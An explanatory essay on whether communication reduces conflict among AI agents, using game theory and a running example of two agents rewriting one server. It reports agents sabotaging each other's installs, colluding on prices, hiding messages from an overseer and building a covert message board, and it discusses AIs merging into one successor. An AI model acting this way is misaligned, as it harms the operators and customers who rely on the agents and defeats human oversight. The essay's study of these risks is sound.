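# Does communication between AI systems reduce conflict among them?

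## What counts as hostility, communication and collusion between AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and that chooses its next action based on the results. Companies now run large numbers of agents, which meet in shared codebases, markets and networks, often while working for different people. Exchanging messages takes them almost no time or money. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this communication makes conflict between agents less likely. Their arguments draw on older work in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

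Suppose a company puts two agents to work on a server that runs a web service written in Python. It instructs one to rewrite the service in Rust and the other to rewrite it in TypeScript, but only one version can run at a time. Neither agent knows that the other exists. The Rust agent installs its version and an hour later finds the TypeScript version running instead. A fault, an intruder or a colleague could have caused the change. The agent reinstalls its version and adds a script that shuts down any replacement, and the TypeScript agent soon does the same.

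If both agents had a message board, either one could explain its instructions, ask who keeps removing its work, and propose that both stop until the company picks a language. That message might end the conflict. It might also be a lie to gain time to lock the other agent out, or the start of an arrangement that suits both agents and cheats the company. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a closely related case with three agents, in which some runs ended by force and others in a truce.

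### Hostility and three kinds of failure

Hostility is action by one agent meant to harm, disable or exploit another. Locking a rival's account is hostile even if the agent leaves a polite note, but writing an insult without doing anything else is not. Because the definition depends on conduct, readers can apply it without settling whether AI systems have feelings.

"Meant to" still requires a judgement about purpose, but an agent's conduct usually provides enough evidence to make one. An agent can accidentally overwrite a file that another agent needed, but a script that searches for the other agent's processes every few seconds and kills them is hard to explain as an accident. Purpose is harder to judge in simpler systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about basic trading algorithms, to which one can hardly ascribe an intent to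 collude.

That survey, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published, sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The categories depend on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which a driver pulls to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which a driver pulls to the left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Neither driver had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle, and each would have done well among drivers trained on the same rules. Communication is the natural remedy when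 there is time for it. If the agents' goals are identical, one can announce its move and the rest can follow, because the announcer has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to do something else.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict very broadly. When agents' goals partly overlap, they count any outcome as conflict if another outcome would have left one agent better off and none worse off. War, lawsuits and overfishing all qualify. In one test they describe, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Such a collapse is a real failure, but it can happen without any agent attacking another. Studying whether agents fight requires a narrower definition: a conflict is a costly contest between agents with differing goals that leaves both worse off than some available settlement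 would have. The two agents that spent all afternoon reinstalling over each other are in conflict in this sense if each would have preferred to stop and ask.

An agent can be hostile with little or no conflict. An agent that disables its rival in one quick move has been hostile, but there was hardly a contest, and the winner may be better off than under any settlement. Similarly, if the Rust agent writes "withdraw or I delete your files" and the TypeScript agent withdraws, the Rust agent has exploited the other without a fight. A message channel could therefore reduce conflict without reducing hostility.

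Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of a third party who was relying on them to act independently. The standard case is a price cartel, where the third party is the customer. Another is an AI system that checks a second system's work and secretly agrees to pass it. Definitions of collusion, including that of Hammond and colleagues, usually require secrecy, and economists separate explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Secrecy is a poor test for AI agents, however, because customers lose whether the agents coordinate secretly or in public. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs, each seeking its own profit. Agents with a private back-channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one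 another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

Agent designers have to consider all three failures together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a remedy for one failure can worsen another, because training agents to defer to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely, while training them in competition may lead to conflict.

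### Four kinds of communication

"Communication" covers messages that differ a great deal in why anyone should believe them.

The simplest form of communication is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. "I will leave your files alone until noon" is cheap talk because the writer gives up nothing by sending it, nothing holds the writer to it, and the reader cannot check it in advance. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such messages can still change everyone's results, because listeners act on what they hear. Whether listeners should believe the speaker depends on the speaker's incentives. A job applicant who wants whichever post suits her ability has no reason to misstate it, while one who wants the better-paid post regardless will claim high ability whether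 or not she has it.

A costly signal is an action that reveals something about the sender because a sender of the wrong kind would lose too much by taking it. The classic example, which Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) takes from the economist Michael Spence, is education: if able workers find study easier, an employer can infer ability from a degree even if the degree taught nothing useful. On the server, an agent might suspend its own work for an hour while it waits for a reply. An agent with time to spare loses little by waiting, and one bent on finishing first loses a lot, so the pause is evidence of patience in a way that the sentence "I am in no hurry" is not. Such signals involve a loss even when everyone is honest. In Sobel's standard model, every type of sender except the lowest ends up worse off than if the receiver had known the truth.

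With verifiable disclosure, the sender reveals information that the receiver can check. The Rust agent could show the company's original instruction with a digital signature, a code that only the company could have produced. Sobel describes the general case as one in which each type of sender has a signal that no other type can send. When senders can prove something, they can come under pressure to do so. Suppose sellers of used cars can prove a car's condition but don't have to. The seller of the best car will prove it. Buyers then infer that any silent seller has a worse car, so the seller of the second-best car gains by proving its condition too, and so on until only the worst car lacks a certificate. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if sellers can supply proof cheaply and buyers know they can. Hammond and colleagues see some promise here for AI agents, because another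 machine might inspect their code.

A commitment is a promise or threat about future conduct that the maker cannot later break, or would lose something by breaking. For example, the Rust agent could commit to staying away until noon by handing its administrator password to a program that returns it at noon. The promise would then hold even if the agent's preferences changed. Commitment can also be harmful, because an agent that can bind itself to a truce can use the same means to bind itself to carry out a threat.

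Any of these can travel over a public or a private channel. A private channel is one that the affected third party cannot read. A truce between the two agents on the server may work equally well over either, but the company is the third party affected. If it can read the board, it can correct a misunderstanding, veto a bad bargain, or notice when an agent breaks its word. Otherwise it learns of the bargain only from the results. Anderson reports that during an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in 2026, one agent set up a hidden message board out of filenames in a software package manager. Ordinary readable text can also serve as a private channel. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues recount, GPT-4, a 2023 model, hid messages in text that an equally capable overseer could read in full, and the overseer missed them 26% of the time.

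### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Two small games explain much of the disagreement about what messages can achieve. In each, two players choose at the same time. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how well an outcome serves a player's goals. Row's payoff is listed first.

The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Its name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect).

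| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, so defection dominates, whatever Row believes about Column's choice. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *p*, Row expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p*. The same reasoning applies to Column, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

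The Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither choice dominates, because hunting stag is better if the other player hunts stag (4 against 2) and hunting hare is better if the other hunts hare (2 against 0). If the other hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 2 for certain, so stag is at least as good as hare only if *p* is at least one half. This threshold rises with the value of the hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) sets that value at 3, so a hunter needs to be at least 75% sure that the partner will hunt stag. Two hunters who both want the stag can still end up with hares because neither is confident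 enough that the other will hunt it.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which players choose without randomizing, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first, but neither can get there from the second by switching alone.

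Which table fits the server example depends on what the agents want. Here, cooperating means stopping to ask the company, and defecting means pressing on and blocking the other agent. If each agent cares only about getting its own version installed, and would press on even if the other stopped to ask, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each would most like a settled answer from the company and sabotages only because it expects sabotage, they are in a Stag Hunt. An observer who sees two agents wrecking each other's work cannot tell which game they are in, since mutual defection is an equilibrium of both. The difference matters because a believed message can change an agent's best choice in the Stag Hunt, but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

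### Repeated play

Agents that share a codebase for weeks interact repeatedly. If they play the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times, the reasoning that leads both to defect in a single game still applies. Both defect in the last round because nothing comes after it. Their choices in the round before can't change that, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. In long games, real people play this way only near the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that the argument assumes too much about what players know of each other's rationality.

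The argument starts from the last round, so it can't be made if nobody knows which round that is. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that Column follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until Row defects and then defecting forever. If Row always cooperates, it can expect 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, a total of 3/(1 − *d*). If Row defects at once, it gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when *d* is one half or more.

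Skyrms uses this calculation to show that repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With the payoffs above and *d* at 0.6, a choice between the trigger strategy and constant defection gives these expected totals:

| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Column plays trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Row always defects** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

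Each player now does best by matching the other's strategy, whether that is trigger or constant defection. Row should cooperate if it thinks Column is at least 50% likely to play trigger. If *d* rises to 0.9, a likelihood of about 6% is enough. Repetition therefore does not guarantee cooperation, but it makes a player's best choice depend on its beliefs about the other player, which a message might change. With a wider choice of strategies, there are many more equilibria, ranging from constant defection to full cooperation, and theory alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

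All this assumes that players recognise each other and remember what happened, but AI agents often do neither. An operator can copy an agent, wipe its memory or give it a new job, so two agents may meet many times without recognising each other. Anthropic also observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose.

### The positions

Economists disagreed about the effects of communication long before AI agents existed. Farrell and Rabin wrote that some economists asked why anyone would tell the truth when lying carries no penalty, while others assumed that communication would lead players to an efficient equilibrium. They thought both views were too extreme. The dispute over AI agents has the same two sides, plus a third.

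One position is that agents will fight less if they can easily message each other, because they can learn what the other wants and settle before either does much damage.

Critics of the view that communication reduces conflict hold that talk without enforcement or proof resolves little between agents whose goals really differ, and that it can cause conflict as well as stop it.

Others worry more about the agents cooperating, because AI systems that communicate to resolve conflicts can use the same channel to collude against the people who rely on them to act independently of each other.

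## The case that communication prevents conflict

The argument that agents will fight less if they can talk has four premises. First, both sides lose something by fighting, so there must be a settlement that both would prefer. Second, agents that fight anyway have missed that settlement, either because each lacked information the other had or because they failed to coordinate. Third, communication can supply both the information and the coordination. Fourth, AI systems can communicate faster and more fully than people, so they should miss fewer settlements. Political scientists and economists developed most of this argument to explain wars and arms races between states.

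### Why a settlement exists

If two states know that a war would harm them both, they could avoid that harm by agreeing in advance to give each side roughly what it could expect to get from the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents states from reaching such agreements.

In Fearon's model, sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. For the two agents on the server, the prize might be the machine's computing time. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and B wins everything otherwise. Whoever wins, fighting leaves A worse off by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B by *c*<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the prize. A therefore expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a fight, and prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both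 sides do better than fighting if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two reductions. If A were stronger and won with probability 0.8, the range would be 0.7 to 0.9, which is just as wide. B would get a worse settlement but would still prefer it to fighting.

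The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize, but the two agents on the server may not be able to, because only one version of the web service can run at a time. Fearon answers that the parties to such disputes can usually compensate each other in some other way, take turns or draw lots, and mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The two agents could draw lots with a 60% chance for Rust. That would give them 0.6 and 0.4 on average, which is 0.1 more for each than fighting would give, provided that the loser accepts the result.

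The model also assumes that neither side likes gambling, so each finds getting half the prize for sure at least as good as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks most national leaders fit this description, but an AI agent with an all-or-nothing task may not. If it needs four-fifths of the computing time to finish its job, half the time is worth nothing to it, and it would rather take a 60% chance of getting everything. A lottery helps here too, because it can give the agent that same chance without a fight.

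A bigger doubt is whether the agents lose anything by fighting. Fearon deliberately leaves out wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. An AI agent that runs up its company's computing bill or keeps knocking its service offline is in a similar position to those leaders, unless its training or instructions make it care about the damage. If a fight reduces each agent's payoff by only 0.01, the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. The agents can still settle, but they gain little by doing so and can easily miss the range.

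### Missing information

Now suppose fighting costs each side 0.1 again, but B believes A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.4. A still insists on at least 0.5. No split satisfies both, so they fight. In general, the range disappears when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the two costs combined.

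| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Settlement possible |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Settlement possible |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Fight |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Settlement possible |

Rational sides could disagree this much only if they knew different things. Fearon takes this from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. On the server, the Rust agent might have a second administrator password that its rival doesn't know about, while the TypeScript agent might have a hidden backup. If they told each other everything, both might conclude that the Rust agent's chance was 0.5, as in the last row of the table. Neither started with that estimate, but any estimate they share restores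 the full range. They can also settle without agreeing exactly, as in the second row, where their estimates still differ by 0.15. They would need to agree much more closely if fighting did only 0.01 of damage to each side, because a difference of more than 0.02 would then be enough to cause a fight.

Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they would have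 had a reason to offer more, but Japan could not simply announce its strength and expect to be believed.

Two sides can also agree about who would win and still fight, if one doesn't know how much the other would lose by fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and A can make B a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that A would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B would lose either 0.1 or 0.3, and A thinks the higher loss is 60% likely. B will accept a demand for 0.7 either way. A demand for 0.9 succeeds only if B's loss would be 0.3, and otherwise leads to a fight worth 0.5 to A. On average the larger demand brings A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of war. If A knew B's loss, it would demand 0.9 when the loss was 0.3 and 0.7 when it was 0.1, never fight, and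 get 0.82 on average. All of that gain goes to A, however, so B has little reason to answer honestly if A asks.

### Fear

Agents can also fight when neither wants anything the other has. In a Stag Hunt, fear that the other will strike first is enough to start a fight. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that a very small amount of this fear can make an arms race certain, and that cheap talk alone can then make one unlikely.

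In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to arm. Arming costs a player *c*, and each player knows only its own cost. A player that arms against an unarmed opponent gains *m*, and a player that stays unarmed against an armed opponent loses *d*.

| Row's payoff | Column arms | Column stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Row arms** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Row stays unarmed** | −*d* | 0 |

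A player whose cost lies between *m* and *d* has Stag Hunt preferences: it wants to arm only if the other does. A player whose cost is below *m* is an aggressor, which arms regardless of what it expects the other to do. Suppose *d* is 10, *m* is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 5% of players are aggressors.

A player that expects its opponent to arm with probability *q* will arm if its own cost is below 0.4(1 − *q*) + 10*q*. Everyone knows that at least 5% of players will arm, so everyone with a cost below 0.88 arms too, which makes 11% of players. But if 11% will arm, everyone with a cost below about 1.46 should arm, which makes 18%. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, although in 90% of pairings neither player is an aggressor. The same thing happens if only one player in a thousand is an aggressor,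 but it takes more steps.

Baliga and Sjöström then let each player send one message, "Hawk" or "Dove", before choosing whether to arm. Every player wants its opponent to stay unarmed and so has a reason to say whatever sounds most peaceful, which makes talk seem useless. They prove that the obvious honest arrangement, in which tougher players say "Hawk" and milder ones say "Dove", always leads to an arms race.

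They found a stranger arrangement that works. The toughest players, including all the aggressors, say Dove, and so do the mildest players, who are the large majority when aggressors are rare. Only the fairly tough players in between say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the mildest players stay unarmed and the toughest arm.

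This is an equilibrium because the three types want different things from the conversation. The toughest players want a defenceless opponent, and saying Dove gives them the best chance of finding one. Fairly tough players mainly want to avoid guessing wrong about what the opponent will do, and saying Hawk means they always know. Mild players say Dove because saying Hawk would draw them into more arms races.

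Without messages, the fairly tough players arm because they fear aggressors, and the mild players arm because they fear the fairly tough ones. Messages stop this spiral because the fairly tough players identify themselves by saying Hawk. A mild player that hears Dove then knows that it faces either another mild player or one of the few very tough ones. If very tough players are rare enough, staying unarmed is worth the risk.

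This works less well when aggressors are more common. If one player in a thousand is an aggressor and the other numbers stay the same, the conditions for this equilibrium imply that neither player arms in 86% of pairings, both arm in fewer than 4%, and in the remaining 10% one player arms against an opponent that trusted it. With 5% aggressors, neither arms in 44% of pairings, both arm in 32%, and one arms alone in 24%.

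Even when talk prevents most arms races, it leaves some players open to exploitation. Baliga and Sjöström argue that no arrangement based on cheap talk can avoid this, because an aggressor will never reveal itself. They suggest that the test ban treaty of 1963 may have been between two sincere doves, and that Hitler was only posing as a dove in his 1935 naval agreement with Britain.

The result depends on several assumptions. Aggressors must be rare, and one player's cost of arming must reveal nothing about the other's. The players must fear each other's motives rather than, say, a false alarm from a faulty warning system, which talk cannot fix. Above all, the gain from arming against an unarmed opponent must be small. If it is large, most players would arm even against an opponent they trusted, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Baliga and Sjöström say talking beforehand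 does not help. This is a serious limit for agents that share a server, since the first to revoke the other's password may win outright. The model also proves only that talk can prevent an arms race, because there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, found another setting in which cheap talk can matter between adversaries. In that model, a threatened state can find new allies, build up its arms or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. When it has those options, diplomatic cheap talk can change what states believe about each other's intentions.

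There is some direct evidence that talking helps people cooperate in a Stag Hunt. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), students who played repeatedly got better at reaching the outcome in which both players hunt the stag, but only when they could communicate.

### Why AIs might do better than people

An AI agent can send another agent its full instructions, its activity logs and its plans within seconds, and the other can read them almost as fast. Human negotiators exchange far less, partly because they have less time and partly because they can't write down everything they know.

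More capable AIs might also be able to show each other how they work. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's framework to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could copy themselves and let each copy inspect the other. States often don't share military information because proving their strength may also expose a weakness. The copies could help avoid this problem by examining everything and sending back only what the originals need for a bargain. In the server example, they might report that the Rust agent has a 60% chance of winning without revealing the password that gives it that chance.

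AIs might even merge. Instead of signing a treaty, two AIs could build a successor whose goal is to carry out the terms they agreed on, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". In a simple version, the successor would pursue a weighted average of their goals, with weight *w* on A's and 1 − *w* on B's. If the successor then took over everything the two AIs controlled, no separate parties would be left to fight each other or break the agreement. People can't merge like this, since even when two companies merge, their employees keep their own ambitions. If AIs could merge easily, they could cooperate with less effort and on a larger scale than any human organisation.

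One objection is that merging still requires a bargain, because each AI wants more weight on its own goal. They can haggle over *w* just as A and B haggled over shares of the prize. AIs that could read their own goals as exact formulas might apply a standard rule for fair division, but they would first have to agree on the rule, and today's language models have no such formulas to read. Merging would still be an improvement, because the AIs would have one dispute instead of an endless series.

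A stronger objection is that poor communication may not be the main obstacle to cooperation. Colleagues in a large company can talk all day, yet they still shirk, fight over budgets and build up their own departments. They know everyone would gain if all this stopped, but they have no way to enforce an agreement to stop. If the same is true of AIs, faster messages will make little difference, and the benefits of inspection and merging will come mostly from making promises binding.

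Smarter AIs also may not understand each other better. An AI that is better at spotting lies will probably be better at telling them too, and nobody knows which skill will improve faster.

Clifton adds that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design a trustworthy successor. Making themselves transparent could also take time and effort, and an AI that stopped to do it might fall dangerously behind its rivals. If so, the AI-specific part of the argument would be weakest when several AIs of similar strength first compete. That part is also much stronger for AIs that can inspect each other than for agents that can only exchange text, which are more like human diplomats who can send messages very quickly.

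### What talk does among people

The best evidence that talk increases cooperation comes from experiments on people. Since the 1950s, researchers have had volunteers play social dilemmas, meaning the Prisoner's Dilemma and versions of it for larger groups. Many of these experiments let some groups talk and compare them with groups that can't.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 such comparisons and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average participant who could talk would be more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was larger in bigger groups, but whether people talked before or during a repeated game made no statistically detectable difference. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, while written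 messages raised it by only 0.46. The smaller figure is more relevant to AI agents because they mostly write to each other.

In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) analysed 2,340 measurements of cooperation from six decades of experiments with 229,528 people to find which features of the games went with more cooperation. Communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for players' behaviour) had the strongest effects.

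The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports these effects in log-odds. After adjustment for features of the studies and their participants, allowing communication added 0.528, which would raise the share of cooperative choices from 50% to about 63%. Sanctions added 0.443, which would raise it from 50% to about 61%. On this evidence, talk without enforcement raised cooperation about as much as enforcement did. But the comparison is between different experiments, so other differences between them could account for part of either figure. The full statistical model explained only about an eighth of the variation in cooperation.

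In the same analysis, cooperation was higher with two-way communication than with one-way messages, which were statistically no better than no communication. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) found something similar within groups in which only some members could talk. Generous participants cooperated more whether or not they had joined the conversation, while self-interested ones cooperated as long as they had taken part.

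Communication also seems to help most where interests conflict most. Jin and colleagues measured conflict with an index *K*, which is the gain from moving everyone from defection to cooperation, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game. A lower *K* means sharper conflict. They estimated the effect of communication as 0.866 − 0.697*K*. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a *K* of 0.4, so communication would raise cooperation from 50% to about 64%. In a milder game with a *K* of 0.8, cooperation would rise from 50% to about 58%. This pattern is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only experiments in which people played with real partners.

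If the pattern is real, it poses a problem for the argument it seems to support. Information and coordination should help most when players want nearly the same thing, and not at all in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. People who cooperate in that game after talking must therefore be responding to something beyond its payoffs.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, list three ways that earlier research suggests talking helps people cooperate. It helps them coordinate, leads them to make promises they feel bound by, and lets them repair an agreement after someone breaks it. Researchers have not settled how much each contributes. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, a study of 216 villagers, describe the exact mechanisms as still "largely unclear".

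This makes it hard to know how much of the evidence from humans applies to AIs. The benefit from coordination should carry over to any agent that understands its payoffs and can read a message, but the benefit from promises may not. People tend to keep their word partly because breaking it makes them feel guilty, whereas an AI agent will keep its word only if its training or incentives lead it to. Language models may pick up the habit of keeping promises from human writing, but a company can also train or instruct an agent to put its task first.

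AI agents also often deal with strangers they will never meet again. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* describes a mathematical model of how strategies spread through a population. In the model, non-binding talk supported cooperation when players dealt with particular neighbours in a network, but it could not sustain cooperation by itself when anonymous players met at random.

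Anwar and Georgalos tested part of this by having people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. With the payoffs they used, a player choosing between always defecting and a trigger strategy (cooperating until the partner defects) should choose the trigger strategy if the partner is at least 27% likely to do the same, so a single believable message could easily be enough to make it the better choice. Without communication, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it only to 85%. People who chatted before every round with another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with the AI, though the gap was no longer statistically significant by the last three games.

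Talking can therefore make people far more cooperative towards an AI. The experiment provides much less evidence about how talking affects the AI, because GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games whether or not it could chat, and it rarely defected first.

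## The case that talk alone settles little and can provoke conflict

A message can prevent a fight only if the reader believes it, and a promise can do so only if the writer will still want to keep it later. Critics of the case for communication argue that both conditions tend to fail when the two sides want different things. A message board then does little for two agents with opposed instructions, because each will write whatever helps it win and knows the other is doing the same. Some critics also argue that messages can start fights that would not otherwise have happened.

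### What a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Suppose the TypeScript agent controls the server's computing time, and the Rust agent needs a share *t* of it. Only the Rust agent knows *t*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The TypeScript agent wants to hand over exactly *t*, because less would break the company's service and more would slow its own work. The Rust agent wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is a safety margin, but no more, because its own budget pays for idle time. If the Rust agent receives a share *a*, its loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)² and the TypeScript agent's loss is (*a* − *t*)².

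The agents can't sustain exact reporting here. If the TypeScript agent believed every figure, the Rust agent would add *b* to its true need. If the TypeScript agent subtracted *b* from every figure, the Rust agent would add 2*b*. But Farrell and Rabin point out that vague messages can work where precise ones fail, because the only lie available may be too big to be tempting.

Suppose the Rust agent can report only "a little" or "a lot", and says "a lot" when its need is above some threshold *x*. If the TypeScript agent hears "a little", its best guess of the need is *x*/2, so it hands over that much. If it hears "a lot", it hands over (1 + *x*)/2. A Rust agent whose need is exactly *x* has to be indifferent between the two amounts, so the share it wants, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between them. That gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

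With *b* at 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 and the two messages result in 0.15 and 0.65. An agent that needs 0.2 would like 0.3, and it tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) derives the rule that each message must cover a range 4*b* longer than the one below it. A third message is therefore impossible at *b* = 0.1, because three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2 and only 1 is available. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the threshold falls to zero and even two messages are too many. The Rust agent can still write whatever it likes, but the TypeScript agent should ignore it.

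The formulas give these results for the most informative arrangement at each level of bias:

| Speaker's bias *b* | Distinct messages | Share of the listener's expected loss that talk removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

So a small difference of interests makes talk less precise, but not worthless. Precision falls most when the speaker asks for the most. With *b* at 0.01, the lowest of the seven messages covers a range of about 0.02, and the highest covers 0.26.

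Agents that can exchange thousands of messages can do slightly better than this by talking for longer. In one of Wolitzky's examples, again with *b* at 0.1, the speaker first says only whether its need is above 0.2. If it is, the two sides draw lots, and with probability 5/9 the speaker may add whether the need is above 0.4. A speaker with a small need is reluctant to exaggerate, because it ends up with far too much if the draw goes the wrong way. The two sides can draw lots by message if each names a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment and they use the last two digits of the sum, which neither can control. This procedure reduces the listener's expected loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

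Longer talk matters more when the bias is larger. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) reports that back-and-forth exchanges can carry some information up to a bias of about 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a single message. At 0.5, even a trusted go-between can't help.

### Bluffing

The Rust agent in this example can have too much computing time. In many contests, neither side can have too much of what they are competing for, so the speaker wants the listener to believe the same thing whatever the truth is.

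In the earlier example of a take-it-or-leave-it demand, A would demand 0.7 of the prize from a B that would lose 0.1 by fighting and 0.9 from a B that would lose 0.3, but A doesn't know which B it faces. Suppose A asks B how much it would lose, and believes the answer. A B that would lose 0.3 keeps 0.1 of the prize if it admits this and 0.3 if it claims it would lose only 0.1. Every B therefore says it would lose 0.1. A learns nothing from this, so it goes back to demanding 0.9 and accepts the same 40% risk of war as before.

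Fearon attributes war between rational states to private information combined with this incentive to misrepresent it. Without the incentive, the sides could share what they know. They fight because each gains by overstating its strength or willingness to fight, and the other side knows that.

This argument has a gap. A speaker that always wants more can still have no reason to lie about which of two things matters more. Wolitzky's example is a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it sells, so it can say which is better without losing anything. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. Two agents fighting over a server might likewise tell each other truthfully whether they care more about memory or processor time, and trade. But the seller has no positive reason to tell the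 truth either, and Wolitzky notes that a slight preference for selling one of the goods might be enough to make the arrangement fail.

### Why "I will cooperate" proves little

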